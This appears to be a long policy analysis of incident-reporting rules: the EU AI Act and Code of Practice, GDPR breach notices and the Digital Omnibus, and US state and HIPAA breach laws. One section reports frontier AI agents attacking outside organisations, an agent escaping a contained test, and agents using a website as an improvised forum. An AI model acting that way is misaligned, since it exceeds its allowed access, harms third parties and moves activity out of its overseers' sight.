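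The final deadline depends partly on when the company judges the incident resolved. An incident counts as resolved when the company has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. If that takes six months, the company must send at least six interim reports. A company that declares an incident resolved early can stop sending updates, but then has only 60 days to explain the cause.

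Article 73 is vaguer about the later reports, setting no date for the complete report that follows an incomplete first one. The provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Unusually, the article also gives the national market surveillance authority that receives the report seven days to take appropriate measures. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident. The Code sets no equivalent deadline for the AI Office, and the state laws set none for their agencies.

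### Companies that haven't signed the Code

By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI had signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the reporting deadlines, and Meta refused to sign.

A company that hasn't signed the Code of Practice still has to report serious incidents under Article 55. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers may show compliance by other appropriate methods. However, such a company has no fixed deadline. If it reported a cyberattack on day 9, the Commission could call that an undue delay, and the company would have to justify its timing. The Commission would probably compare that timing with the Code's five days, so the Code may influence even companies that rejected it.

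EU regulators will assume that a provider that signs and follows the Code meets the corresponding duties in the Act, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Code is voluntary, so a signatory that misses a deadline by a day hasn't automatically broken the law, but it would lose that assumption and have to defend the delay under Article 55.

### The draft guidelines and the Digital Omnibus

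Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September, almost two months late, and took comments until 7 November. In May 2026 its web page still had only the draft, and the Commission seems not to have published a final version since.

The draft wouldn't settle the questions about frontier models, because the European Commission limited it to high-risk systems and left out Article 55. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, the Commission published a separate template for general-purpose models on 4 November 2025, which follows the Code's list of required information. Companies can use the template to see what to include in a report, but it gives them little help in deciding whether to report.

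According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the draft would have providers in sectors with equivalent reporting duties, such as critical infrastructure under the NIS2 cybersecurity directive, use Article 73 only for fundamental rights violations and report everything else under their sector's rules. The two-day limit for infrastructure failures could therefore apply less often than the text of Article 73 suggests.

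In July 2026, the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI amended the AI Act. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the amendment postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027 and for high-risk systems inside regulated products until August 2028. A separate proposal, also called a Digital Omnibus, would extend the GDPR's 72-hour deadline.

The amendment doesn't seem to have moved Article 73's own start date. In September 2026, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act still gave that date as 2 August 2026. The postponement probably suspends the duty in practice, though, because only providers of high-risk systems have to report, and the rules that make a system high-risk don't yet apply. A cautious lawyer could answer that Article 73 is in a different chapter, and that a hiring system is high-risk by its nature even if its provider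 doesn't have to meet the other requirements yet.

Some national authorities might not have been ready to receive reports in any case. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to tell the Commission about their single points of contact for market surveillance, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a Chinese business news report.

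### Disputes over what counts as serious

The Act defines a serious incident using terms such as "serious harm" and "indirectly leads to", but doesn't specify how much harm or how long a chain of causes they cover. DLA Piper reports that industry has criticised these terms as undefined or vague, because companies can't easily build reporting procedures around them.

The vagueness has already affected what companies report to the AI Office. In September 2026, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May. The researchers alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it couldn't confirm the allegation. Euractiv's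 *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the AI Office knew about the episode and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal incident report. OpenAI had reported its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but not a separate episode in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv inferred that the company might be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly.

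A narrow reading of the Code is easy to defend for RubyGems if the agents never got in. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't, and signatories have to include near-miss data only when it relates to an incident they are already reporting. The website is a harder case because the Code covers a "serious cybersecurity breach" without defining one. If the agents wrote to the site without permission, OpenAI could call that minor misuse, but the site's owner might disagree.

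*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses and incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents, which the EU rules don't require. Covering near misses would make the RubyGems case reportable, but it would also increase the number of reports, and someone would still have to decide which near misses were serious enough.

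Another dispute is whether the reporting rules cover models that a company hasn't released. The Act exempts research, testing and development of models before they reach the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported that it's unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a contained test and affects real systems. Legal commentators disagreed about whether the Hugging Face attack, which involved unreleased models, was reportable. Küsters (August 2026) concluded in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably fell outside the reporting rules because of the exemption. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it was reportable but that future incidents might not be.

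Signatories have less room to rely on the exemption because they committed to reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which, according to the Code's recitals, includes development before a model's release. A signatory could still argue that the Code can't extend the Act, but it would be arguing against its own commitment.

### What the AI Office can enforce

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't penalise violations during the first year. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations of models and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).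 For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $600 million. California, New York or Illinois could fine a company at most $1 million for a first failure to report.

The AI Office has few people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chairs of the Code's safety chapter had supported a proposal for 100 staff in the AI safety unit alone. The Office has also opened a complaint tool and a channel for whistleblowers, which might reveal incidents that companies choose not to report.

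The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had hacked outside organisations. It did so after deciding that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarised Euronews reporting.

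Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had also asked both companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. The Commission would probably not have needed to ask for the number if incident reports had given it a full count. Uuk also describes an open letter in which several civil society groups argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to check those declarations.

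The Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies on 6 December 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that formal investigations could open that month.

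## The GDPR's 72-hour breach notice

The EU's AI reporting rules are too new to have much of a record, but since 25 May 2018 the GDPR has given organisations 72 hours to report a personal data breach to a data protection authority. By January 2026 they had filed about 905,000 notifications in the European Economic Area and the UK. That total is the sum of the country figures, some of them estimates, in the law firm DLA Piper's annual *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026).

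The duty is far broader than any of the AI rules. It applies to every controller, meaning any organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, from a village dentist to Meta. Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* explains that a breach includes the destruction, loss or alteration of data as well as unauthorised access or disclosure. Ransomware that locks a hospital out of its own records is therefore a breach even if the attackers copy nothing, and so is sending a patient's letter to the wrong person.

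### What a controller has to report

The controller judges how much risk the breach poses to people, and its duties depend on the answer.

| Risk to people | Tell the authority (Article 33) | Tell the people affected (Article 34) | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | No | No | A thief takes a laptop with strong encryption, and the company has a backup |
| Some risk | Yes, within 72 hours where feasible | No | An employee emails a list of customers' names and addresses to the wrong company |
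| High risk | Yes, within 72 hours where feasible | Yes, without undue delay | Attackers publish patients' medical records |

Article 34 sets no number of hours for telling affected people about a breach. A controller doesn't have to notify them if it had encrypted the data or has since removed the high risk. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, the controller can make a public announcement instead.

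Under Article 33, a controller must report a breach to the authority unless it has reason to think that a risk was unlikely. It must also document every breach, including those it doesn't report, so that the authority can check its judgement later.

A notification must describe the breach, its likely consequences and the controller's response, give a contact point, and estimate how many people and records the breach affected. A controller that doesn't yet have all of this information can supply it in phases. If it sends nothing within 72 hours, it must explain the delay when it does report. Thomas Helbing notes that controllers can also bundle notifications. This helps a company that suffers many similar small breaches in a short period.

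Under Guidelines 9/2022 from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2022), which brings together the national authorities, a controller can report an incident and, if it then finds there was no breach, tell the authority so without penalty. Failing to notify can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fines therefore give a controller in doubt a reason to report.

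### When a controller becomes "aware"

The 72 hours start when the controller becomes aware of the breach. Under the EDPB's guidelines, the controller is aware once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. The period can start before the controller knows who was responsible, how many people are affected or how the intruder got in.

A controller can sometimes be aware of a breach without investigating. If an employee loses an unencrypted USB stick, the controller becomes aware when it realises the stick is missing, even though it can't tell whether anyone has read the files. If a stranger sends in a customer's bank statement that they received by mistake, the controller is aware at once.

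In other cases the first sign is ambiguous. The guidelines allow a short investigation to establish whether a breach has happened, and the 72 hours don't run during that time. Suppose a customer tells a shop on Monday morning about a fraudulent email that quotes a genuine recent order. The shop starts checking immediately and finds an intruder in its order database at 3 p.m. on Wednesday. Its 72 hours end at 3 p.m. on Saturday, more than five days after the customer's warning.

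A controller could use this allowance to postpone the deadline by investigating slowly. The guidelines therefore call for the investigation to start as soon as possible, and note that the GDPR already requires controllers to have measures to establish promptly whether a breach has occurred. If the shop had left the customer's message unread for two weeks, an authority could reasonably count the 72 hours from the day a prompt check would have found the intruder.

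A processor, meaning a company that handles data on a controller's behalf, must notify the controller of a breach "without undue delay", but Article 33 sets no number of hours. According to the guidelines, the controller is aware of the breach once the processor has informed it. If a cloud provider discovers a breach on day 0 and tells its customer on day 10, the customer could still report on time on day 13.

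### The Twitter and Booking.com fines

Two well-known fines tested these rules, and both turned on when the clock started.

In December 2020 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Twitter €450,000 for failing to notify a breach promptly and document it properly. According to CookieLawInfo, this was the first cross-border GDPR decision to fine a US technology company. A bug in Twitter's Android app had made some users' protected posts public. Twitter's Irish subsidiary was the controller, and its US parent was the processor and handled the bug report. Staff in the US recognised that the bug was probably a personal data breach, but some days passed before the subsidiary's data protection officer learned of it.

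The subsidiary reported the breach well within 72 hours of learning about it. It argued that the clock had started when it learned of the breach, which fits the wording of the EDPB's guidelines. The Commission disagreed, holding that a controller has to make sure its processor tells it about breaches, and that the subsidiary should have been aware once staff at the parent had assessed the bug as a likely breach.

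Twitter's argument was reasonable, because Article 33 counts from the controller "having become aware", not from when it ought to have become aware, and the processor has its own duty to notify the controller promptly. If the processor is slow, one could say that it has broken the law and the controller hasn't. But the practical case for the Commission's approach is stronger, because otherwise a corporate group could gain time by being badly organised. That case is weaker when the processor is an unrelated company whose internal procedures the controller can't inspect.

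The Dutch data protection authority reasoned similarly in a decision published in 2021 that fined Booking.com, the hotel reservation website. Fraudsters had tricked hotel staff into revealing login details for Booking.com's system and gained access to guests' reservations. A hotel told its contact at Booking.com that someone posing as hotel staff had been approaching guests, but the contact was slow to tell the security team. Booking.com counted its 72 hours from the end of the security team's investigation and by that count reported in time. The authority held that the company should have been aware of the breach earlier, when the hotel's repeated complaints had already given it enough information.

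So each company reported within 72 hours of what it considered the start, and each was late because the regulator chose an earlier one. In both cases the delay was inside the organisation or the group, between the people who first had the facts and the people whose job was to report them. The companies needed a quicker route from a customer contact or an engineer to the people who file the notice, which a longer deadline wouldn't have provided.

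The two decisions also bear on whose knowledge counts as the company's, which the US state AI laws leave open. European regulators have counted the knowledge of an account manager and of engineers at a parent company. American courts do not have to follow these decisions, but a frontier developer would be taking a risk if it assumed that its reporting deadline starts to run only when its legal team learns of an incident.

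### How many notifications arrive

Breach notifications rose by an average of 66% compared with the GDPR's first year, according to an analysis by the law firm Linklaters cited by CookieLawInfo. Growth then levelled off, but it picked up again in the year to 27 January 2026. DLA Piper put that year's average at 443 notifications a day, up 22% from 363 the year before and above 400 for the first time.

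The cause of the rise is uncertain. DLA Piper attributes it to more cyberattacks in one passage but calls the cause unclear in another, where it suggests that media attention and new incident-reporting laws may have made companies more alert. The country figures don't fit a uniform rise in attacks. Germany, the Netherlands, France and Poland account for more than three quarters of the increase. France's count rose from 4,377 to 9,335, while Finland's and Norway's fell slightly.

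Part of the rise may not be real, because Germany and the Netherlands hadn't published full figures for 2025 and DLA Piper extended the daily average from the months it had. Those two countries account for about 44% of the recorded increase.

Differences between countries are much larger than changes from year to year. The table shows a selection from the survey. The fines are each country's total for all GDPR violations since 2018, and France's total may include fines under other privacy rules.

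| Country | Notifications, year to 27 January 2026 | Per 100,000 people | GDPR fines since 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 39,773 | 224 | €350 million |
| Denmark | 9,982 | 167 | €0.9 million |
| Ireland | 5,906 | 113 | €4.0 billion |
| Poland | 19,065 | 49 | €22 million |
| Germany | 34,467 | 41 | €137 million |
| UK | 10,603 | 15 | €90 million |
| France | 9,335 | 14 | €1.1 billion |
| Italy | 2,465 | 4 | €277 million |
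| Romania | 249 | 1.4 | €1.9 million |

Dutch organisations file about 55 times as many notifications per head as Italian ones and about 160 times as many as Romanian ones. All three countries apply the same GDPR article, with the same reporting threshold and 72-hour deadline, so the length of the deadline can't explain these differences.

Some of the gap has ordinary explanations. Many multinational companies have their European headquarters in Ireland and file reports there on breaches that affect people across the EU, which inflates the Irish figure. The Netherlands had a national breach notification law from 2016, so its companies had more than two years' practice before the GDPR applied. A country where more of daily life happens online will probably have more breaches to report.

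This probably doesn't account for a 55-fold difference. Suppose notifiable breaches are equally common per head in the Netherlands and Italy. If Dutch organisations are reporting correctly, Italian ones are failing to report about 98% of their notifiable breaches. If Italian organisations are reporting correctly, about 98% of Dutch notifications are needless. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, with organisations in the two countries interpreting the threshold quite differently, but the counts alone can't show where.

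Heavier fines don't seem to explain the differences in reporting rates either. Denmark has one of the highest reporting rates and less than €1 million in total fines, while Italy has fined companies €277 million and receives very few reports. This is a weak test, because the totals cover every kind of violation and a few large cases dominate them. The fines that DLA Piper singles out from 2025 concern weak security, missing legal grounds for using data, poor transparency and transfers of data abroad, and none is for late notice. A company that follows the news of GDPR fines would learn to worry much more about its security and data transfers than about the 72-hour deadline.

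### Late and needless notifications

Notification counts don't show how many notifications were on time, because one filed on day 30 counts the same as one filed on day 2. DLA Piper's survey doesn't measure what share arrived after 72 hours. The authorities are in a better position to know how many were late, since every late notification must include the reasons for the delay.

Figures that rely on controllers' own dates will tend to understate lateness. A controller that counts the 72 hours from the end of its investigation, as Twitter and Booking.com did, will record its notification as on time, and it will appear so unless the authority investigates.

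There is reason to suspect that some reports are needless, but they are hard to count. The law firm DLA Piper describes the authorities as "inundated with notifications" and keen to concentrate on serious incidents. This is the firm's impression, but the authorities' backing for a proposal that would relieve them of many reports supports it.

Over-reporting means filing a notice the law doesn't require, such as a report of the loss of a properly encrypted laptop. It is easy to confuse with filing a notice that is required but unhelpful. Article 33 requires a company to report a misdirected customer list, for example, even though the report may be of little use to the authority. Better guidance can reduce over-reporting, but only a change in the law can remove reports that are both compulsory and unhelpful.

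Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about a breach, because notifying the regulator can lead to fines and lawsuits. DLA Piper reports that the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million for security failings connected with a 2023 breach. People who learn of a breach may also sue. In 2025 the English Court of Appeal ruled, in a case about pension statements sent to old addresses, that claimants don't have to show that their distress reached a minimum level of seriousness. Fear that someone might misuse their data can be enough if it is objectively justified. In another case, the Irish Supreme Court expected awards for distress alone to be "very, very modest", but the total could still be large if a breach affects a million people.

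Not notifying also carries risk, because regulators can find security failures without a breach notice. Germany's federal data protection commissioner fined a telecommunications company €30 million for security weaknesses in its customer accounts after an investigation that did not begin with a breach notification.

### The Commission's proposal

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus that would amend the GDPR and several other EU digital laws. DLA Piper summarises three changes to breach reporting:

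- controllers would notify the authority only of breaches likely to cause a high risk to people
- they would have 96 hours instead of 72
- they would file through a single portal, which ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would run

The Commission's main reason is duplication. One attack can trigger the GDPR, the NIS2 cybersecurity directive, and DORA, the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, each with its own form, recipient and deadline. The company would instead file once, and the portal would pass the information to each authority entitled to it. Conventus Law adds that the EDPB would draw up the notification template and that a transitional clause would cover the period until the portal opens.

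A portal would help most when a breach involves many authorities. A company with a main establishment in the EU can usually deal with a single lead authority for a cross-border breach. Under the EDPB's updated guidelines, a company with no establishment in the EU can't do this, even if it has appointed a representative there. It must notify the authority of every member state where affected people live, within the same 72 hours.

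The extra 24 hours would mostly help organisations that only the GDPR covers, many of them small. If one of them became aware of a breach on Friday evening, it would have until Tuesday evening instead of Monday evening, which gives it a second working day. An operator of essential services would still have to send an early warning under NIS2 within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. Having already written the NIS2 notification, it would have little use for another day to write the GDPR one.

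The change in threshold matters more. It would remove the middle row of the first table in this section, so a controller would report to the authority largely the same breaches it tells people about. In the misdirected customer list example, the controller would no longer have to tell anyone.

This would save much paperwork, but it would also remove a check on controllers' risk assessments. At present the authority sees breaches that a controller has judged risky but not highly risky, and if it disagrees, it can order the controller to inform the people affected. Under the proposal, a controller that wrongly classed a serious breach as moderate would tell neither the authority nor the victims, and the mistake might surface only if someone complained. The main safeguard would then be the controller's internal record of breaches, which an authority has to ask to see.

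### The authorities' response

In a joint opinion in February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU institutions' own use of data, supported both the higher threshold and the longer deadline. According to the press release on the opinion, EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, they did so because the changes would cut the burden on organisations without affecting the protection of personal data. datenschutz notizen's *Digital Omnibus Part 2* contrasts their express support for the higher threshold with their view of many other parts of the reform. For example, they strongly opposed the plan to narrow the definition of personal data.

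The regulators' view deserves weight because they read the notifications and know what they would lose. But they also stand to gain, since they would have less to read. If the moderate-risk reports are as useless as they imply, regulators could save time without protecting people less, but outsiders can't check that without knowing what those reports led to.

The authorities' objections on breach reporting were about details. Inside Privacy's *EU regulators issue opinion on revisions of GDPR and other data laws* lists two:

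- Other EU laws would keep their own deadlines, some as short as 24 hours. The authorities wanted more harmonisation, because a single portal with several clocks would still confuse the companies using it.
- The Commission would have the power to revise the EDPB's template and its list of circumstances that make a breach high-risk. The authorities cautioned against this. With a threshold of high risk, whoever controls that list largely controls what companies have to report.

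The authorities also wanted strong security for the portal because notifications often include sensitive information, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. A central store of recent breach reports would be an attractive target, especially since some would describe weaknesses that companies haven't yet repaired. In a later opinion on cybersecurity law, the authorities still said they "strongly support" a single portal (EDPB and EDPS, 2026).

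Privacy campaigners were more hostile. DLA Piper quotes them calling the Omnibus a "death by a thousand cuts" for the GDPR, though they were criticising the package as a whole.

### Where the proposal stands

The single portal met more resistance from governments than from the authorities. Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026), which contains comments that member states sent in early 2026, refers to a joint paper by the Netherlands, Italy, Germany, Spain, Sweden and France. The six countries called a single entry point an inadequate answer to the differences between reporting laws. They preferred to harmonise the rules and give companies an EU information point. They had a good argument, since a shared form doesn't help much if each law defines an incident differently, but harmonising the laws is slower and harder than building a portal.

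The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The position replaces the EU portal with a national entry point in each member state, alongside an EU-level information point (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). A company that has to report in five countries could therefore still face five entry points, although the Council also wants provisions for cross-border notification. In its comments on the entry point, Denmark told the Council that it would have preferred a stronger mandate for simplification.

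The Council accepted the idea of longer deadlines and changing which breaches organisations must notify. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026), a Spanish analysis from early November, stressed that no right or obligation had changed yet. The Council and the European Parliament can begin negotiations only once the Parliament has agreed its own position.

Some preparation has gone ahead anyway. The EDPB adopted a common template for breach notifications on 10 June 2026 and opened it for comment, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*. A common template could be useful whatever happens to the deadline, especially to companies that now fill in a different form for each country.

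The EU is considering a longer deadline and a higher threshold for breach notices while New York and Illinois are adopting the GDPR's current 72-hour deadline for AI incidents. The two cases are only partly comparable, because the state AI laws already have a much higher threshold than the GDPR would have even after the change. The EU's authorities mainly wanted fewer minor reports, and a law that covers a handful of developers and a few grave events is unlikely to produce many of them.

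## Data breach notice laws in the United States

US state breach notice laws began about fifteen years before the GDPR applied. They mainly require companies to write to the people whose data leaked, who are then supposed to protect themselves, whereas the GDPR requires companies to report most breaches to a regulator and tell the public only about the worst. After two decades, researchers still disagree about whether the US approach works.

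### How the laws spread

California passed the first state data breach notice law in 2002, and it took effect in 2003. Joe Simitian, a state legislator who co-introduced the bill, attributed its passage to "a spelling error, an afterthought, an unrelated concern with digital signatures" and several other accidents (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011, *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*). He wanted the law so that people who knew about a breach could protect themselves and companies would have an incentive to improve their security.

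Laws took effect in eight more states in 2005 and another 19 in 2006, and by the end of 2009 only five states had none. Alabama and South Dakota were the last to adopt one, in 2018, according to *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023).

A company's duty to notify people of a data breach depends on where those people live. If a shop in Oregon loses the records of customers in California, it has to follow California's law when it notifies them. A national company may therefore have to follow dozens of state laws after a single breach.

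States differ on when a breach requires a notice. In 2009, at least 25 states required one once it was reasonable to assume that an unauthorised person had acquired the data, while others required one only if harm was also reasonably likely. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026), a consumer group's survey of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, lists 36 states that also require companies to notify the attorney general or another agency, though only 21 states publish these reports in a searchable form.

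### From "without unreasonable delay" to 30 days

The early laws rarely set a deadline in days. They required notice "in the most expedient time possible" or "without unreasonable delay", and most states still use wording like this. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, which campaigns for stricter laws, calls these standards vague and difficult to enforce. The criticism is fair, because a state with the old wording can punish a 70-day delay only by showing that it was unreasonable in the circumstances, while a state with a 30-day limit only has to show that the limit has passed. By the group's count, 20 states had a fixed number of days at the start of 2026.

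| Deadline for telling residents | States, as of 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|
| 30 days | California, Florida, New York, Washington, Colorado |
| 45 days | Ohio, Arizona, Tennessee, Indiana, Wisconsin, Alabama, Oregon, New Mexico, Rhode Island, Vermont |
| 60 days | Texas, Louisiana, Connecticut, Delaware, South Dakota |
| No fixed number | The other 30 states and the District of Columbia |

New York and California recently joined the states with 30-day deadlines. New York has required notice within 30 days of discovery since 21 December 2024, according to Hunton's *New York Data Breach Notification Law Updated*. Governor Newsom signed California's change, SB 446, on 3 October 2025, four days after he signed the state's frontier AI law. SB 446 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

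California and New York both let a company delay notice if the police need it to. California also lets a company delay for as long as it needs to determine the scope of the breach and restore its systems, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 446* analysis explains. New York's amendment removed a similar allowance, according to Alston & Bird's *New York Amends Data Breach Notification Law with Immediate Implications*.

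Suppose a company with customers in California and New York discovers a breach on 1 March but can't work out whose records leaked until 20 April. It could lawfully wait until about 20 April to notify Californians, but it would have to notify New Yorkers by 31 March, either by guessing which of them were affected or by warning all of its customers there. California's rule gives a company more time for a difficult investigation, but it is easier to abuse because the company decides how much investigating it needs to do.

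In California, a company that has a breach affecting more than 500 residents must send the attorney general a sample of its notice within 15 days of notifying them. The attorney general may therefore learn of a breach after the residents do, and as late as 45 days after the company discovered it, even without any extension.

Washington cut its notice deadline to 30 days in March 2020 and may shorten it much more. The Washington State Attorney General's Office's *2024 Data Breach Report* (2024) asks the legislature for a three-day limit and cites the GDPR's 72-hour limit as proof that this is reasonable. The comparison is poor because the GDPR's limit covers only the notice to the authority, which a company can send before it knows whose records leaked.

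The attorney general's evidence on harm comes from a 2006 survey for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. In that survey, 30% of victims who took six months or more to discover the misuse of their data had to spend at least $1,000, compared with 10% of those who discovered it sooner. That is a good reason to warn people within weeks, but it is little help in judging how much better notice on day 3 is than notice on day 30.

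### Sixty days for health data

The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, gives hospitals, insurers and other covered organisations 60 days from discovering a breach to notify patients and the health department, HHS. HHS publishes every report of a breach affecting 500 people or more. *Business Associates' Involvement in US Health Care Data Breaches* counts 6,612 of these between October 2009 and December 2025, affecting 637.8 million people. That is far more than the US population, so many people must be counted more than once.

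These public data allow a rough test of whether organisations meet the deadline. Neprash, McGlave and colleagues (2022) compiled a list of 374 ransomware attacks on American health care organisations between 2016 and 2021 for *Trends in Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals*. They drew on news reports, press releases and criminals' forums as well as official records, and checked each attack against the HHS database, which had reports of 290 of them. Of these reports, 203 (70%) reached HHS more than 60 days after the attack.

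This probably overstates how many organisations broke the law, because the researchers counted from the attack, while HIPAA counts from discovery of the breach. The time between attack and discovery is shorter for ransomware than for most breaches, since the attackers reveal themselves when they lock the files. But a hospital could argue that on the day of the attack it knew only that its computers had stopped working, and learned weeks later that patients' data was at risk.

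That argument can't easily explain why reporting became slower. In 2016, 17 of 35 reported attacks missed the 60-day mark, compared with 53 of 72 in 2021. The number reported after more than 120 days also rose substantially in 2020 and 2021. Attacks had become larger by then and investigations may have taken longer, but organisations had also had more time to get used to the rule.

The other 84 attacks don't appear in the HHS database. Some probably affected fewer than 500 people, and HHS doesn't publish reports of breaches that small. An organisation also doesn't have to report if it can show a low probability that the attackers compromised patient data. Neprash and colleagues suggest that other organisations may have been confused about whether to report an attack that encrypted data without removing it.

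### A penalty for lateness alone

HHS announced its first settlement over late breach notice in January 2017, with Presence Health, a Chicago-area hospital network. Neprash and colleagues were therefore not quite right to blame the late reports on the lack of any sanction for missing the 60-day deadline.

On 22 October 2013, Presence discovered that paper operating-room schedules naming 836 patients had gone missing from a surgery centre. Its 60-day deadline for giving notice was 21 December. The law firm McDonald Hopkins reports that Presence notified HHS, the patients and the press between 101 and 106 days after the discovery, about six weeks late. According to Troutman's *Report Data Breaches On Time or Pay the Price*, Presence blamed miscommunication among the staff responsible for handling the breach. Investigators then found that Presence had also notified patients late about other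 breaches in 2015 and 2016.

Presence agreed to pay $475,000, or about $570 for each patient on the schedules, and to follow a corrective plan. The penalty could have been much higher, because the settlement document treated every late day as a separate violation. *First HIPAA enforcement action for lack of timely breach notification settles* (Dissent, 2017), a post on a breach-tracking site, remarked that the original incident didn't seem to have made the news. HHS had punished a delay in a case that apparently drew little attention, which ought to have worried other hospitals. But the settlement came three years after the late notice, and it was so obscure that health researchers overlooked it in 2022. The worsening ransomware figures suggest that it didn't worry many organisations.

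### Whether a fixed deadline speeds up notices

An analysis of companies' incident records, reposted to the BreachExchange mailing list in 2018, found that most organisations took about the same time to notify people under state laws that set a number of days as under those with vague wording. Only 11% were slower under the vaguely worded laws.

Fixed deadlines may still be useful, because a few strict states may speed up notices across the whole country. A comparison between states would miss this effect. A company with customers in 40 states usually runs one investigation and sends one batch of letters. If Florida gives it 30 days, people in states with vague laws will often get their letters at the same time. The same analysis found that most organisations gave priority to the states with a fixed limit.

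The time organisations take to discover a breach is often the larger part of the delay, and no notice deadline limits it. In Washington State, the average life of a breach rose from 139 days in 2018 to 277 days in 2019, mostly because organisations took much longer to discover breaches, according to the *Washington State Attorney General's Office 2019 Data Breach Report*.

Nobody seems to have published a good test of whether notices cluster just before a deadline. Such a test would need the discovery and notice dates for many breaches, but public databases often list only the notice date. Neprash and colleagues had to find attack dates elsewhere. Recent changes in New York and California offer a chance to test this, since each state replaced vague wording with a 30-day limit on a known date. If the limits work as legislators hope, notices there should get faster soon after the change. If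 companies treat the limit as a target, many notices should arrive between days 25 and 30, including some that would previously have gone out sooner.

### Whether the laws reduce identity theft

Most researchers have asked the broader question of whether notice laws reduce identity theft. They can study this because states adopted the laws in different years, for reasons that had little to do with how much identity theft they had. Romanosky and colleagues found that states with more identity theft hadn't passed their laws earlier or faster.

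Romanosky and colleagues took the identity theft complaints that consumers in each state had sent to the FTC from 2002 to 2009 and divided them into half-years, which gave 800 observations. They estimated how complaints changed after a state's law took effect, allowing for national trends, lasting differences between states, income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud. In the published version, they estimated that complaints fell by 6.1%. A pre-publication version gave 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. An even earlier version, with data only up to 2007, estimated a 2% fall, as the security writer Bruce Schneier reported at the time in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*.

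The estimate is less plausible than it first appears. The researchers describe it as a fall in breach-related identity theft, but they measured all identity theft complaints, because the FTC's figures don't separate out thefts that began with a breach. By their own account, breaches caused at most 35% of identity thefts with a known source. For the total to fall by 6%, breach-related theft would have to fall by about 17%, and by more if breaches cause a smaller share. Letters could have had such a large effect if they also led people to guard against other kinds of theft. The researchers found some evidence of an effect about a year after adoption but none at 18 months or later, and stricter laws did no better than lenient ones.

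Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, extended the FTC data to 2020 and studied provisions separately. Using a method called synthetic control, he compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted average of states that hadn't, choosing the weights so that the average closely tracked the state's identity theft reports before the change. Any gap that opened afterwards is his estimate of the effect. The last column of the table gives his measure of how badly the average matched beforehand, where zero is a perfect match.

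| Provision | Change in identity theft reports | Mismatch before adoption |
|---|---|---|
| First breach notice law | −5.6% | 0.113 |
| Notice to a state regulator | −9.6% | 0.073 |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −7.7% | 0.021 |
| Any fixed time limit | −9.3% | 0.459 |
| Right of consumers to sue | −3.4% | 0.026 |
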